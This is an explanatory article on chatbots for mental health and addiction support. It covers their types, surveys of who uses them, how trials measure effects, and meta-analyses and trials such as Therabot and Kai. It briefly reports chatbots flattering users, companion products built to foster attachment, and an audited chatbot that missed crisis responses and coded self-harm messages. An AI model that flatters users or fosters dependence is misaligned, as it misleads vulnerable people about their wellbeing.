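# Chatbots in mental health and addiction support: what trials and deployments show

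## What are these chatbots, who uses them, and how are they tested?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in writing or aloud. People use chatbots for help with low mood, anxiety, loneliness, drinking and drug use. Clinicians and companies designed some of these programs for mental health. Others, such as ChatGPT, are general-purpose tools that people have chosen to use this way. Before asking whether chatbots work, it helps to sort them by how they produce replies and what their makers offer them for, because these two things affect what can go wrong and what evidence exists.

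### Four kinds of system

A scripted therapy chatbot picks its replies from text that its designers wrote in advance. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods these chatbots usually use, which are decision trees, fixed options, keyword matching and "intent recognition", or sorting a message into one of a limited set of expected meanings. A generative therapy chatbot composes its replies with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. Its developers typically add clinical instructions, further training and safety filters. Both types are purpose-built chatbots. A companion chatbot, such as those on Character.AI, plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, handles all sorts of questions and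 tasks, and emotional support is one of its many uses.

Suppose a student types that she has failed an exam and will never amount to anything. A scripted chatbot matches her message, through words like "failed" and "never", to the closest category its designers defined, such as "all-or-nothing thinking". It then sends the reply stored for that category, perhaps a line of sympathy and two buttons for choosing whether to look at the thought again. Someone who had failed a driving test would get the same reply. A generative chatbot composes its reply as it goes. Its model processes the whole conversation and the developer's instructions, then assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The program draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The reply may mention the subject of the exam or a remark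 she made about her father ten messages earlier, and the same message may get a different reply tomorrow.

Clinicians can read every sentence of a scripted chatbot before release, which is impossible for a generative one. However, a scripted chatbot responds poorly to anything its writers did not expect.

The boundaries between types of chatbot are not always clear. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) puts Character.AI and ChatGPT in a single class because neither product claims to address mental health. This is a fair description of their regulatory position, but it leaves out a difference that matters when something goes wrong. Companion products are designed to encourage attachment, while attachment to an assistant is mostly a by-product of using it.

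The oldest of these programs is ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum presented in 1966. It imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who turns a client's words into questions. In an example from *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a user mentions issues with their mother, and the program finds the keyword and asks to hear more about the mother. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Weizenbaum was surprised that users found this comforting, and he went on to argue against treating mental disorders with chatbots. For decades afterwards, developers used similar if–then rules. Woebot, which dates from 2017, and its rivals Wysa and Tess used them to deliver structured self-help exercises. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. Wysa now mixes generative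 AI into its fixed framework, according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, while Woebot's maker closed its app in 2025. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. They invited users of both purpose-built and general products, but all 18 participants used general assistants.

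### How many people use them

The most familiar estimate, that one in eight American adolescents and young adults have used generative AI for mental health advice, is out of date. It comes from *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among Adolescents* (2025), a research letter by Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and colleagues, who asked people aged 12 to 21 about seeking "advice or help when feeling sad, angry, or nervous". Of 1,058 respondents, 13.1% had used generative AI for this, as had 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21, HealthDay (2025) reported. A similar survey of 1,009 people in November 2025 found that the overall share was 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). That is close to the 19.8% who had received counselling from a professional. RAND's description of the newer question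 also includes feeling "stressed", which may account for some of the increase, but probably not all of it, since the share rose by more than 40%.

Of the young people who had asked a chatbot for such advice, 63% had told nobody. About 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but RAND's researchers treat this rating with caution because chatbots tend to flatter their users. Some of these young people were already in contact with the health system. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) found that the odds of using a chatbot were 1.89 times as high among those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health.

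Two polls of American adults, taken in consecutive weeks of early 2026, gave similar estimates of how many use chatbots for emotional support. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center and found that one in ten did. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 16% had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, but this included people who only wanted to look something up. In the same poll, 9% of adults had talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion. Age makes a large difference in both polls. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, the share who get emotional support from chatbots falls from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over. Fewer people use chatbots for companionship, only 7% even in the youngest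 group.

The broadest recent survey of young people is a Gallup study from November 2026, which covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot.

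Much higher figures for adults also circulate. In a sample of Americans who had mental health conditions and already used language models, 48.7% used them for psychological support. This result is the source of the most prominent claim, that nearly half of people use the models this way, but such a selective sample is a poor guide to use among the general public.

### Why people turn to them

People use these chatbots in large part because care is hard to get. Vecchione and colleagues cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in the United States in 2025, and a 2022 survey in which 60% of therapists were taking no new patients. One of their interviewees could not pay $200 for therapy and found even a discounted online rate too expensive, whereas a chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health, compared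 with 14% of insured adults, which is consistent with this explanation.

Stigma keeps people away even from help that is available to them. Several of the interviewees had friends or family to talk to but did not want to burden them. Another told Vecchione and colleagues, "I feel no shame or judgment when I am using this chatbot", but felt judged by real people even while knowing that they were not judging. Few had set out to find a substitute for a therapist. They began with emails or coursework, gradually moved on to personal matters, and in some cases noticed the shift only when a conversation upset them. The interviews show how this happens but not how common it is, because there were only eighteen interviewees, all chosen because they were regular users.

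Larger surveys suggest that convenience matters more than cost. Among people who had used AI for any physical or mental health question, 65% told KFF that wanting a quick answer was a major reason. Fewer cited privacy (36%), the cost of seeing a provider (19%), or having no regular provider or no appointment (18%, but 38% among users under 30). Teenagers who use companion chatbots most often cited entertainment (30%) and curiosity (28%), while 18% cited advice and 6% feeling less lonely, according to a Common Sense Media survey that Wright (2025) presented to a US Food and Drug Administration committee in *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*.

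### How researchers test them

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to use the chatbot or to join a control group for comparison. Apart from chance differences, the two groups are then alike, even in traits that nobody thought to measure. If the chatbot group does better by more than chance would plausibly produce, the chatbot is the likely cause.

How to interpret a trial's result depends heavily on what the control group gets. People in a waiting-list control group get nothing during the trial and are offered the treatment afterwards. Because they know they are waiting, they may put off other steps that would have helped them, while people given the chatbot may expect to improve. A good result against a waiting list therefore combines the effect of the program's content with the effects of attention and hope. An active control group gets some other treatment or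 activity, such as a self-help book or sessions with a counsellor. Matching a counsellor is a far stronger result than narrowly beating a waiting list, provided the trial was large enough to detect a difference.

Many trials measure outcomes with two short questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. On the PHQ-9, people rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms over the past two weeks, from "not at all" (0) to "nearly every day" (3). Totals range from 0 to 27, and scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. The ninth question is about thoughts of death or self-harm, so researchers who use the PHQ-9 collect information about risk even if they didn't plan to. The GAD-7 covers seven symptoms of anxiety in the same way, with totals from 0 to 21 and thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 for mild, moderate and severe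 anxiety. Both questionnaires rely on self-report, and neither provides a diagnosis.

To compare trials that used different questionnaires, reviewers convert results into an effect size, most often Hedges' g:

g = J × (control average − chatbot average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. J is a correction for small samples, roughly 1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9), where N is the number of people in both groups together. If two groups of 20 finish with average PHQ-9 scores of 12 (control) and 10 (chatbot), and the standard deviation is 5, the difference is 0.4 standard deviations, J is 0.98, and g is about 0.39. By the usual benchmarks, which Du and colleagues also use, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But g doesn't show the difference in the original units, which here is two points out of 27. Clinicians commonly look for a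 drop of about five points before they call one patient's improvement meaningful.

A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the estimate. Researchers usually report the 95% interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repeated studies. In the example with 20 people per group, the interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.0, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight harm to a large benefit. With 200 per group and the same averages, it narrows to about 0.2 to 0.6. If the interval includes zero, the trial did not establish a difference, but one may still exist.

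People abandon apps, which can badly distort trial results. If 100 people get a chatbot and 40 stop because it does nothing for them, the remaining 60 will probably look healthier than all 100 would have. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to and uses statistics to fill in or model the missing scores. A per-protocol analysis counts only those who used the program as planned, which usually makes the program look more effective than it is.

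Trials should also record adverse events. These are any harmful or unwanted events during the trial, such as a panic attack, a hospital admission or a broken leg, whether or not the treatment caused them. Researchers count them all because they often cannot establish the cause of a single case, but a higher number in one group can indicate that the treatment contributed.

Deployment data come from ordinary use and include conversation logs, ratings, complaints and user surveys. They have no comparison group, so they cannot show whether a chatbot helped. In one survey that Wright cites, 63.4% of users reported that talking to language models improved their mental health. But people tend to seek help when they feel at their worst, and many would have felt better some weeks later anyway. A randomised trial estimates what would have happened without the chatbot.

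Deployment data cover people and events that trials leave out. In their review, Du and colleagues excluded studies of people at risk of suicide or with psychotic disorders, so the pooled results do not cover some of the people a bad reply could harm most. Trials can also miss rare harms. When researchers see no case of a harm among 200 participants, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 200, or 1.5% (statisticians call this the rule of three). Among a million users, that would be about 15,000 people.

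In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a generative therapy chatbot from Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. Clinicians confirmed three conversations about self-harm in which the user received no crisis resources, a failure too rare for a trial of ordinary size to find reliably. They also found a user who had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. A separate program that scans messages for danger did not react when the user later wrote only in the code. The audit cannot show whether Ash's users fared better than they would have without it.

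Some developers test chatbots on simulated users instead, which exposes no real person to a bad answer. In *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), one language model plays 100 invented people at various levels of suicide risk, and another grades the chatbot's replies against a checklist from clinicians. The method measures safety, not benefit. It also depends on how realistic the simulated users are. Early ones wrote tidy paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely, until the developers instructed them to end conversations that weren't helping.

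## How much do chatbots reduce depression and anxiety?

People who use a therapy chatbot for a few weeks end up, on average, slightly less depressed than people who do not, and probably slightly less anxious. The evidence comes from meta-analyses, which average the results of many trials and give more weight to the more precise ones. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots in the management of depressive and anxiety symptoms* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) covered 39 randomised trials. It found effects in favour of the chatbots for depression (g = 0.31, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.46; 38 trials, 7,401 people) and anxiety (g = 0.28, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.51; 34 trials, 7,621 people). Both effects are small by the usual benchmarks. Most of the trials reported no systematic data on harm, so these results cover only benefit.

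### What an effect of 0.31 amounts to

If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5, a g of 0.31 is about 1.5 points out of 27, with a confidence interval of 0.9 to 2.3 points.

It also helps to imagine picking one chatbot user and one member of the control group at random and asking which of them is less depressed at the end. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the chance that it is the chatbot user is

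probability = Φ(g ÷ √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The √2 is there because the gap between two random people varies more than one person's score does. For g = 0.31 the answer is Φ(0.22), or about 59%. A useless chatbot would score 50%.

A difference of 1.5 points is less than a third of the five-point drop that clinicians commonly look for. But clinicians apply that threshold to one patient's change over time, and some people can improve a lot even when the average effect is small. Assume, for illustration, that the control group improves by 2 points on average and that individual changes have a standard deviation of 5. The chatbot group would then improve by 3.5 points on average, and 38% of its members would improve by five points or more, compared with 27% of the control group. That is about one extra person in every nine, so a small average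 effect from a cheap program could still be worth having.

### Who benefits

The average also combines very different groups. Sohn and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.64 in clinical samples, 0.34 in people with symptoms below the clinical level, and 0.07 in nonclinical samples, where the interval included zero. On a scale with a standard deviation of 5 points, the effect is about three points for the clinical samples and a third of a point for the nonclinical ones.

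Eight of the ten clinical trials behind the 0.64 recruited people for a condition other than depression, such as diabetes, insomnia, irritable bowel syndrome or chronic pain, so the figure is not the effect on patients with depression. One of the eight tested a program that coached 20 people with Parkinson's disease on smiling and speech. The two exceptions were a trial of 17 adolescents and the trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot. With trials this varied, the interval around 0.64 is wide, from 0.20 to 1.09.

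Lack of room to improve seems to explain the tiny nonclinical effect better than regression to the mean does. A student who starts with a PHQ-9 score of 3 cannot drop by five points. Sohn and colleagues warn that regression to the mean, the drift of people who join at a low point back towards their normal level, may account for part of the pattern. But in a randomised trial the control group drifts back too, so comparing the groups largely cancels this out.

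### Why the reviews disagree

Sohn and colleagues cite earlier pooled estimates for depression of 0.29, 0.64 and 0.82, and recent reviews differ as well. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Mu and colleagues, 2026) covers only participants with at least mild symptoms and chatbots based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to question unhelpful thoughts and change unhelpful habits. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress and Promoting Health Behaviors* (Hui and colleagues, 2025) studies adolescents and young adults. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes only trials that used the PHQ-9. The newest review, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and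 depression symptoms* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026, but none of its ten trials is more recent than 2024.

| Review | What it covers | Depression, g or equivalent (95% interval) | Anxiety (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues | 39 trials, any population | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) |
| Mu and colleagues | 29 trials, CBT chatbots, adults with symptoms | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) |
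| Hui and colleagues | 31 trials, ages 15 to 39 | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.58) |
| Huang and colleagues | 11 trials, PHQ-9 only | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) | not covered |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 trials, CBT chatbots, adults | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| Du and colleagues | 15 studies, ages 14 and over | 0.28 (0.09 to 0.48) | 0.33 (−0.03 to 0.69) |

Differences in who took part explain some of the spread. Mu and colleagues left out a trial of new mothers and a trial of health workers in Malawi because participants did not need symptoms to join. Sohn and colleagues included both and classified them as nonclinical. Yuan and colleagues also included both, but classified the mothers as clinically diagnosed and the health workers as having symptoms below the clinical level.

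The gap between 0.31 and 0.55, though, may be mostly arithmetic. Sohn and colleagues divided the difference between groups by the standard deviation of people's scores at the end of the trial. Mu and colleagues compared how much each group had changed, and so divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The two are related by

SD of changes = SD of scores × √(2 × (1 − r))

where r is the correlation between people's scores before and after. Where a trial did not report what was needed, Mu and colleagues assumed r = 0.85 for depression. The square root is then 0.55, so the same benefit looks nearly twice as large. A difference of 1.55 points with a standard deviation of 5 gives 0.31 by one method and 0.57 by the other. Mu and colleagues credit their larger effect to the focus on CBT. But converting their 0.55 back gives about 0.30, which leaves little for CBT to explain. This conversion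 is rough, since some trials did report their own figures. Even so, nobody should multiply 0.55 by 5 and promise patients almost three points.

The effect also varied with the control group. In Yuan and colleagues' review, the effect on depression was 0.53 against a book or e-book, 0.19 against a waiting list, and 0.09, indistinguishable from zero, against conventional care. The larger effect against books than against a waiting list is surprising, because books are probably not worse than no treatment. However, all four of the trials in students and young people used a book as the control, while the largest waiting-list trial was the one in Malawi, where the effect was only 0.07. Age, setting and type of control all changed together, and ten trials are too few to separate their effects. Mu and colleagues found no significant difference between active and passive controls, but their "active"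 category ranged from other treatments to usual care.

*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion among university students* reports an effect on depression of 0.41 against inactive or low-intensity controls. The toughest test is a comparison with another conversational program. In two trials that compared a chatbot called MYLO with such a program, students' depression scores slightly favoured the other program, but the interval was so wide that either could have a large advantage.

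The reviews agree least about anxiety. Yuan and colleagues found essentially no effect, and their interval excludes effects above 0.15. They suggest that the content of the programs partly explains this. Exposure, in which a person gradually faces what they fear, is a mainstay of treatment for anxiety disorders, but only one of their ten trials included it. This explanation is plausible, but no trial in the review tested it directly.

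### What to expect in a new setting

A clinic that is thinking of offering a chatbot needs to know more than the average effect. It needs a prediction interval, which estimates the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting would fall:

prediction interval ≈ g ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, τ is the standard deviation of true effects across settings, and t is a multiplier of about 2 when there are many trials. Adding trials shrinks SE but not τ, which reflects real differences between programs, users and controls. For depression, Mu and colleagues report a confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.70 and a prediction interval of −0.13 to 1.23.

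Chatbots can have a real average benefit even when the prediction interval crosses zero, but in some settings they may not help, or people using them may even do slightly worse than the controls. Based on Mu and colleagues' figures, the true effect would be zero or negative in about one setting in twenty. That share seems to be higher for generative chatbots. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 trials across depression, anxiety and other problems and found an average effect of 0.30, with a prediction interval from −0.85 to 1.67. Based on its estimate of how much effects vary, roughly three settings in ten would see no benefit.

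When Mu and colleagues removed five outlying trials, the average rose to 0.65 and the prediction interval no longer crossed zero. They take this as a sign that the result is robust, but it is weak support because discarding the results that fit worst will narrow almost any interval. One of the five was the largest trial in the review, a study of 1,489 Canadian students.

### How far to trust the averages

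Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of the 39 trials they reviewed to be at high risk of bias, mostly because of how the trials measured outcomes. Drug trials can use a dummy pill to keep patients from knowing which group they are in (blinding), but people who chat with a program for a month know they are doing so. They also fill in the questionnaires themselves, so hope, gratitude or a sense of what the researchers want can lower their scores even if their mood hasn't changed.

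Du and colleagues and Sohn and colleagues used the same assessment tool but disagreed about the risk of bias from measurement. Du and colleagues rated it low because the trials used validated questionnaires. Sohn and colleagues have the better case, because validation shows that a questionnaire captures depression in general but does not stop participants who know which group they are in from answering more cheerfully.

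It is unclear how much this inflates the results. Yuan and colleagues cite evidence from psychotherapy trials that self-reports do not necessarily exaggerate benefits. In Mu and colleagues' review, the trials at low risk of bias showed the largest effect on depression (0.78). If poor methods had created the benefit, these trials would be expected to show a smaller effect. But there were only four of them, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

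Unpublished trials may also make chatbots look more effective than they are. With 20 people in each group, a trial needs an effect size of roughly 0.6 to reach statistical significance. If researchers or journals leave disappointing small trials unpublished, the small trials that do appear will show bigger effects than the large ones. Sohn and colleagues used Egger's test to check for this pattern and found it for depression (p = 0.002) but not for anxiety. Yuan and colleagues also found it for depression. Mu and colleagues did not find it. The test is unreliable when effects vary as much between trials as they do here, so these results are at most weak evidence of publication bias.

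Du and colleagues dismissed publication bias partly because overturning their result would take 920 unpublished trials with no effect. But that calculation only tests whether the effect would remain statistically significant, and a handful of missing trials could still make it much smaller. Zhang and colleagues modeled the bias and estimated that significant results were about 3.5 times as likely as other results to appear in their data. Correcting for this should normally lower the estimated effect, but here the estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.54 and became far less precise, so the corrected figure is of little use for judging the true size of the effect.

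In 16 of Mu and colleagues' 29 trials, the researchers analysed only people who finished, which tends to exaggerate the chatbot's benefit. On average, 22% of participants dropped out.

The benefit also seems to fade. Mu and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.55 straight after treatment, but 0.32 in the nine trials that followed up with participants later. For anxiety, the later effect was 0.19, with an interval that included zero. Only a third of the trials contributed later data, so part of the decline may reflect which trials those were. Earlier evidence points in the same direction. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) surveyed 14 earlier reviews, and one of the largest, with 32 studies, had found no significant long-term effects.

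Mu and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence with GRADE, a standard scheme for this. They rated it low for depression, both after treatment and at follow-up, and for anxiety after treatment. They rated it very low for anxiety at follow-up, so better trials could well change these numbers.

### Scripted and generative chatbots compared

Du and colleagues, four of the five of whom work for a Beijing technology company, set out to compare scripted and generative chatbots directly. For depression, they found effect sizes of 0.27 for scripted chatbots (interval 0.02 to 0.51) and 0.41 for generative ones (interval −0.73 to 1.55). Only the scripted result is statistically significant, but the generative estimate is too imprecise to conclude that generative chatbots do not work.

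The estimated effect on depression is higher for generative chatbots than for scripted ones, but it rests on three studies. That is too few to show much about how effects vary, so the interval is very wide. It includes zero, the scripted chatbots' 0.27, and effects far above the benchmark for large. Finding out whether the two types differ requires testing the difference itself. When Du and colleagues did so, generative chatbots came out ahead by 0.10 on depression, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.75, which is compatible with a clear advantage for either type or no difference at all. For anxiety, generative chatbots led by 0.53, again with an interval that included zero.

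Zhang and colleagues reviewed more trials of generative chatbots, 14 in all, and found an effect on depression of 0.49, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.96, which just excludes zero. The effect on anxiety was 0.43, but the interval, from −0.18 to 1.03, included zero. None of the trials was at low risk of bias. Chatbots designed mainly for company and emotional support had much larger effects than those designed for set tasks, 0.77 against 0.01. With so few trials, that difference is worth studying further but is a poor basis for designing a product.

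Other reviewers found no significant difference between scripted and generative chatbots either, but they sometimes disagree about which chatbots are which type. Sohn and colleagues class the Chinese chatbot XiaoE as scripted and XiaoNan as generative, while Yuan and colleagues do the reverse. Some trials of chatbots classed as generative predate ChatGPT, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

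Pooling trial results will be a slow way to settle the question, because the difference may be small. A head-to-head trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations. That total of about 3,200 is more than twice the size of the largest trial that Sohn and colleagues found.

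## Do generative therapy chatbots work better than the alternatives?

Generative therapy chatbots relieve depression and anxiety better than no treatment over a month or two. It is much less clear whether they work better than a therapist, a workbook or ordinary ChatGPT. The main trials each compared a chatbot with something different, and some of the most impressive results look weaker given what the comparison groups received.

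### Compared with a waiting list: Therabot

Researchers at Dartmouth College began developing Therabot in 2019. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, they built its training set themselves from current best practice in psychotherapy, including CBT. A summary from the university's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health describes this material as dialogues between expert therapists and patients. If a user types that they feel nervous and overwhelmed, Therabot might suggest taking a step back and asking why. In tests of earlier versions, more than 90% of its replies were consistent with good therapeutic practice.

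For the trial, published in 2025, the team used ads on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. On average, they sent 260 messages and spent about six hours on it, which Dartmouth equates to eight therapy sessions.

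Therabot's users improved more than people on the waiting list in all three conditions, at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth reports that symptoms fell by 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. These percentages compare users with their own starting points, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway, which can be large. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial of a different chatbot, in which the control group received a digital workbook and viewed it for an average of 16 minutes in six weeks. That group's anxiety scores also fell by 31%. The two trials had different participants, so the match is a coincidence, but it shows that a before-and-after percentage is little evidence of a chatbot's effect without the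 control group's figure.

Nobody in the Therabot trial was assigned to cognitive therapy, so when its senior author, Nicholas Jacobson, called the results comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy", he was comparing them with results from other studies. Patients in those studies may have been more or less ill and more or less likely to recover on their own. The finding that users felt a bond with Therabot similar to what patients report with human therapists also relies on a comparison with other studies. In its summary, C4TBH calls for a trial with an active control and a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy.

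The trial also tested the chatbot in combination with human supervision. Staff read the conversations, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. Michael Heinz, the first author, says no generative chatbot is ready to work fully on its own in mental health.

In Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), Heinz and colleagues argue for specialised chatbots because companion chatbots can be very engaging, but their makers have not trained or evaluated them to treat clinical-level symptoms. This is a good reason to want specialised chatbots, but a trial that compares them with a waiting list cannot show that they work better than ordinary ones. People who spent six hours typing to an ordinary chatbot might have improved just as much.

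### Compared with group therapy: Kai

The largest of these trials of a generative chatbot did include human-led care. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Kai works inside WhatsApp or iMessage, combines generated conversation with structured exercises from CBT and other therapies, and sends prompts in the morning and evening. Licensed clinicians reviewed messages that its software flagged as high-risk. The group therapy consisted of twelve weekly 90-minute sessions led by a clinical psychologist.

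After 12 weeks, the Kai group's anxiety had fallen by 2.17 points more on the GAD-7 than the therapy group's, and by 2.15 points more than the waiting list's. Subtracting one from the other gives the effect of group therapy itself:

group therapy − waiting list = (Kai − waiting list) − (Kai − group therapy) = −2.15 − (−2.17) = +0.02

Group therapy did no better for anxiety than waiting did, so the claim that Kai beat group therapy on anxiety adds almost nothing to the claim that it beat a waiting list. Drug researchers often include an established treatment in a trial partly to check the trial itself. If that treatment shows no effect, something about the setting, the patients or the way staff delivered it may have kept it from working.

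Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) give the scores in each group in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, a second report on what is evidently the same trial. They count 977 students rather than 995, and their results differ slightly.

| Average score | Start | 12 weeks | 3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7): Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
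| Anxiety: group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Anxiety: waiting list | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Depression (PHQ-9): Kai | 7.6 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Depression: group therapy | 8.2 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Depression: waiting list | 7.9 | 8.9 | 8.8 |

Anxiety fell by about 0.9 points among Kai's users and rose by about 1.2 among the other students, so more than half of the gap comes from the comparison groups getting worse. The gap is still real, because random assignment meant that all three groups faced the same events. Keeping people steady through a bad period is also a benefit. But it would be misleading to say that Kai reduced its users' anxiety by two points.

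Group therapy may have failed partly because the groups were large. They had about 20 members, which leaves less than five minutes per person in a 90-minute session. Attendance was good, averaging 10.3 of the 12 sessions, so it doesn't explain the failure. In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani points out that the trial took place during prolonged stress and uncertainty in Israel, when a weekly group may not have been enough for some students. This is plausible but doesn't fit all the results, because symptoms of post-traumatic stress fell slightly in all three arms of the trial, including the waiting list, while anxiety rose in two of them.

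The comparison is fairer for depression, where group therapy also beat the waiting list, by 1.25 points to Kai's 1.91. The 0.65-point difference between Kai and group therapy (interval 0.01 to 1.30) was not statistically significant under the stricter threshold the researchers used because they were testing five outcomes. For well-being, group therapy had a small advantage over waiting, and Kai beat group therapy by 5.72 points on a scale from 0 to 100 in the *JAMA Network Open* report. That is stronger evidence of superiority than the anxiety result, although Kai's exercises on gratitude and personal strengths directly targeted well-being.

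Three months after the programme ended, Kai's users still had better anxiety scores than the other groups, by 1.65 points over group therapy and 2.08 over the waiting list, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). Their depression scores were 1.79 points better than the waiting list's but did not differ significantly from the therapy group's. Only 64% of students completed this follow-up. The three groups lost nearly equal shares, which makes it less likely that dropout created these differences, but the students who left one group could still differ from those who left another.

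Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot. An assistant with no ties to the company handled the random assignment, and the analysts did not know which group was which. However, the students knew which group they were in, and they rated their own symptoms. The researchers registered the trial on 12 May 2025, about a month after they began collecting data, so the registration protects less against changes of plan than an earlier one would have.

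Shoshani told HCPLive that she would not describe the result as AI being "better than therapy". The trial paper, as quoted in Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, describes the likely role of such chatbots as "an adjunct or early intervention tool". This more cautious interpretation fits the data better than the headline comparison does.

Generative AI may not be necessary for results like Kai's. The review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes an earlier trial in which four weeks with Woebot, a scripted chatbot, reduced depression about as much as a clinician-led CBT group. This is weak evidence because the trial reported no significance tests.

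### Compared with ChatGPT

For many people, the realistic alternative to a therapy chatbot is the general assistant already on their phone. Kuta (2026) compared the two in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a study of 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. One group of 44 used ChatMind, a generative chatbot that follows solution-focused brief therapy, in which the client sets a goal and looks for small steps towards it. Another 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot. The remaining 43 only filled in questionnaires and got access to ChatMind afterwards. Both chatbot groups were told to hold three conversations a week for three weeks.

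Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind, and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT, than in the questionnaire-only group. The two chatbots differed by only 0.19 points. On a second depression questionnaire, and on anxiety and well-being, neither chatbot did significantly better than no chatbot, and neither beat the other.

The trial is far too small to show that specialised design adds nothing. The interval around the 0.19-point difference runs from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 in ChatGPT's. At one end, ChatMind would have about twice ChatGPT's benefit, and at the other it would have almost none. Kuta's team had calculated that 16 people per group would be enough to detect an effect size of 1.24, which is several times the average for chatbots. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.2 between two chatbots, they would have needed about 400 people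 per group. They acknowledged this limitation and called the trial a pilot.

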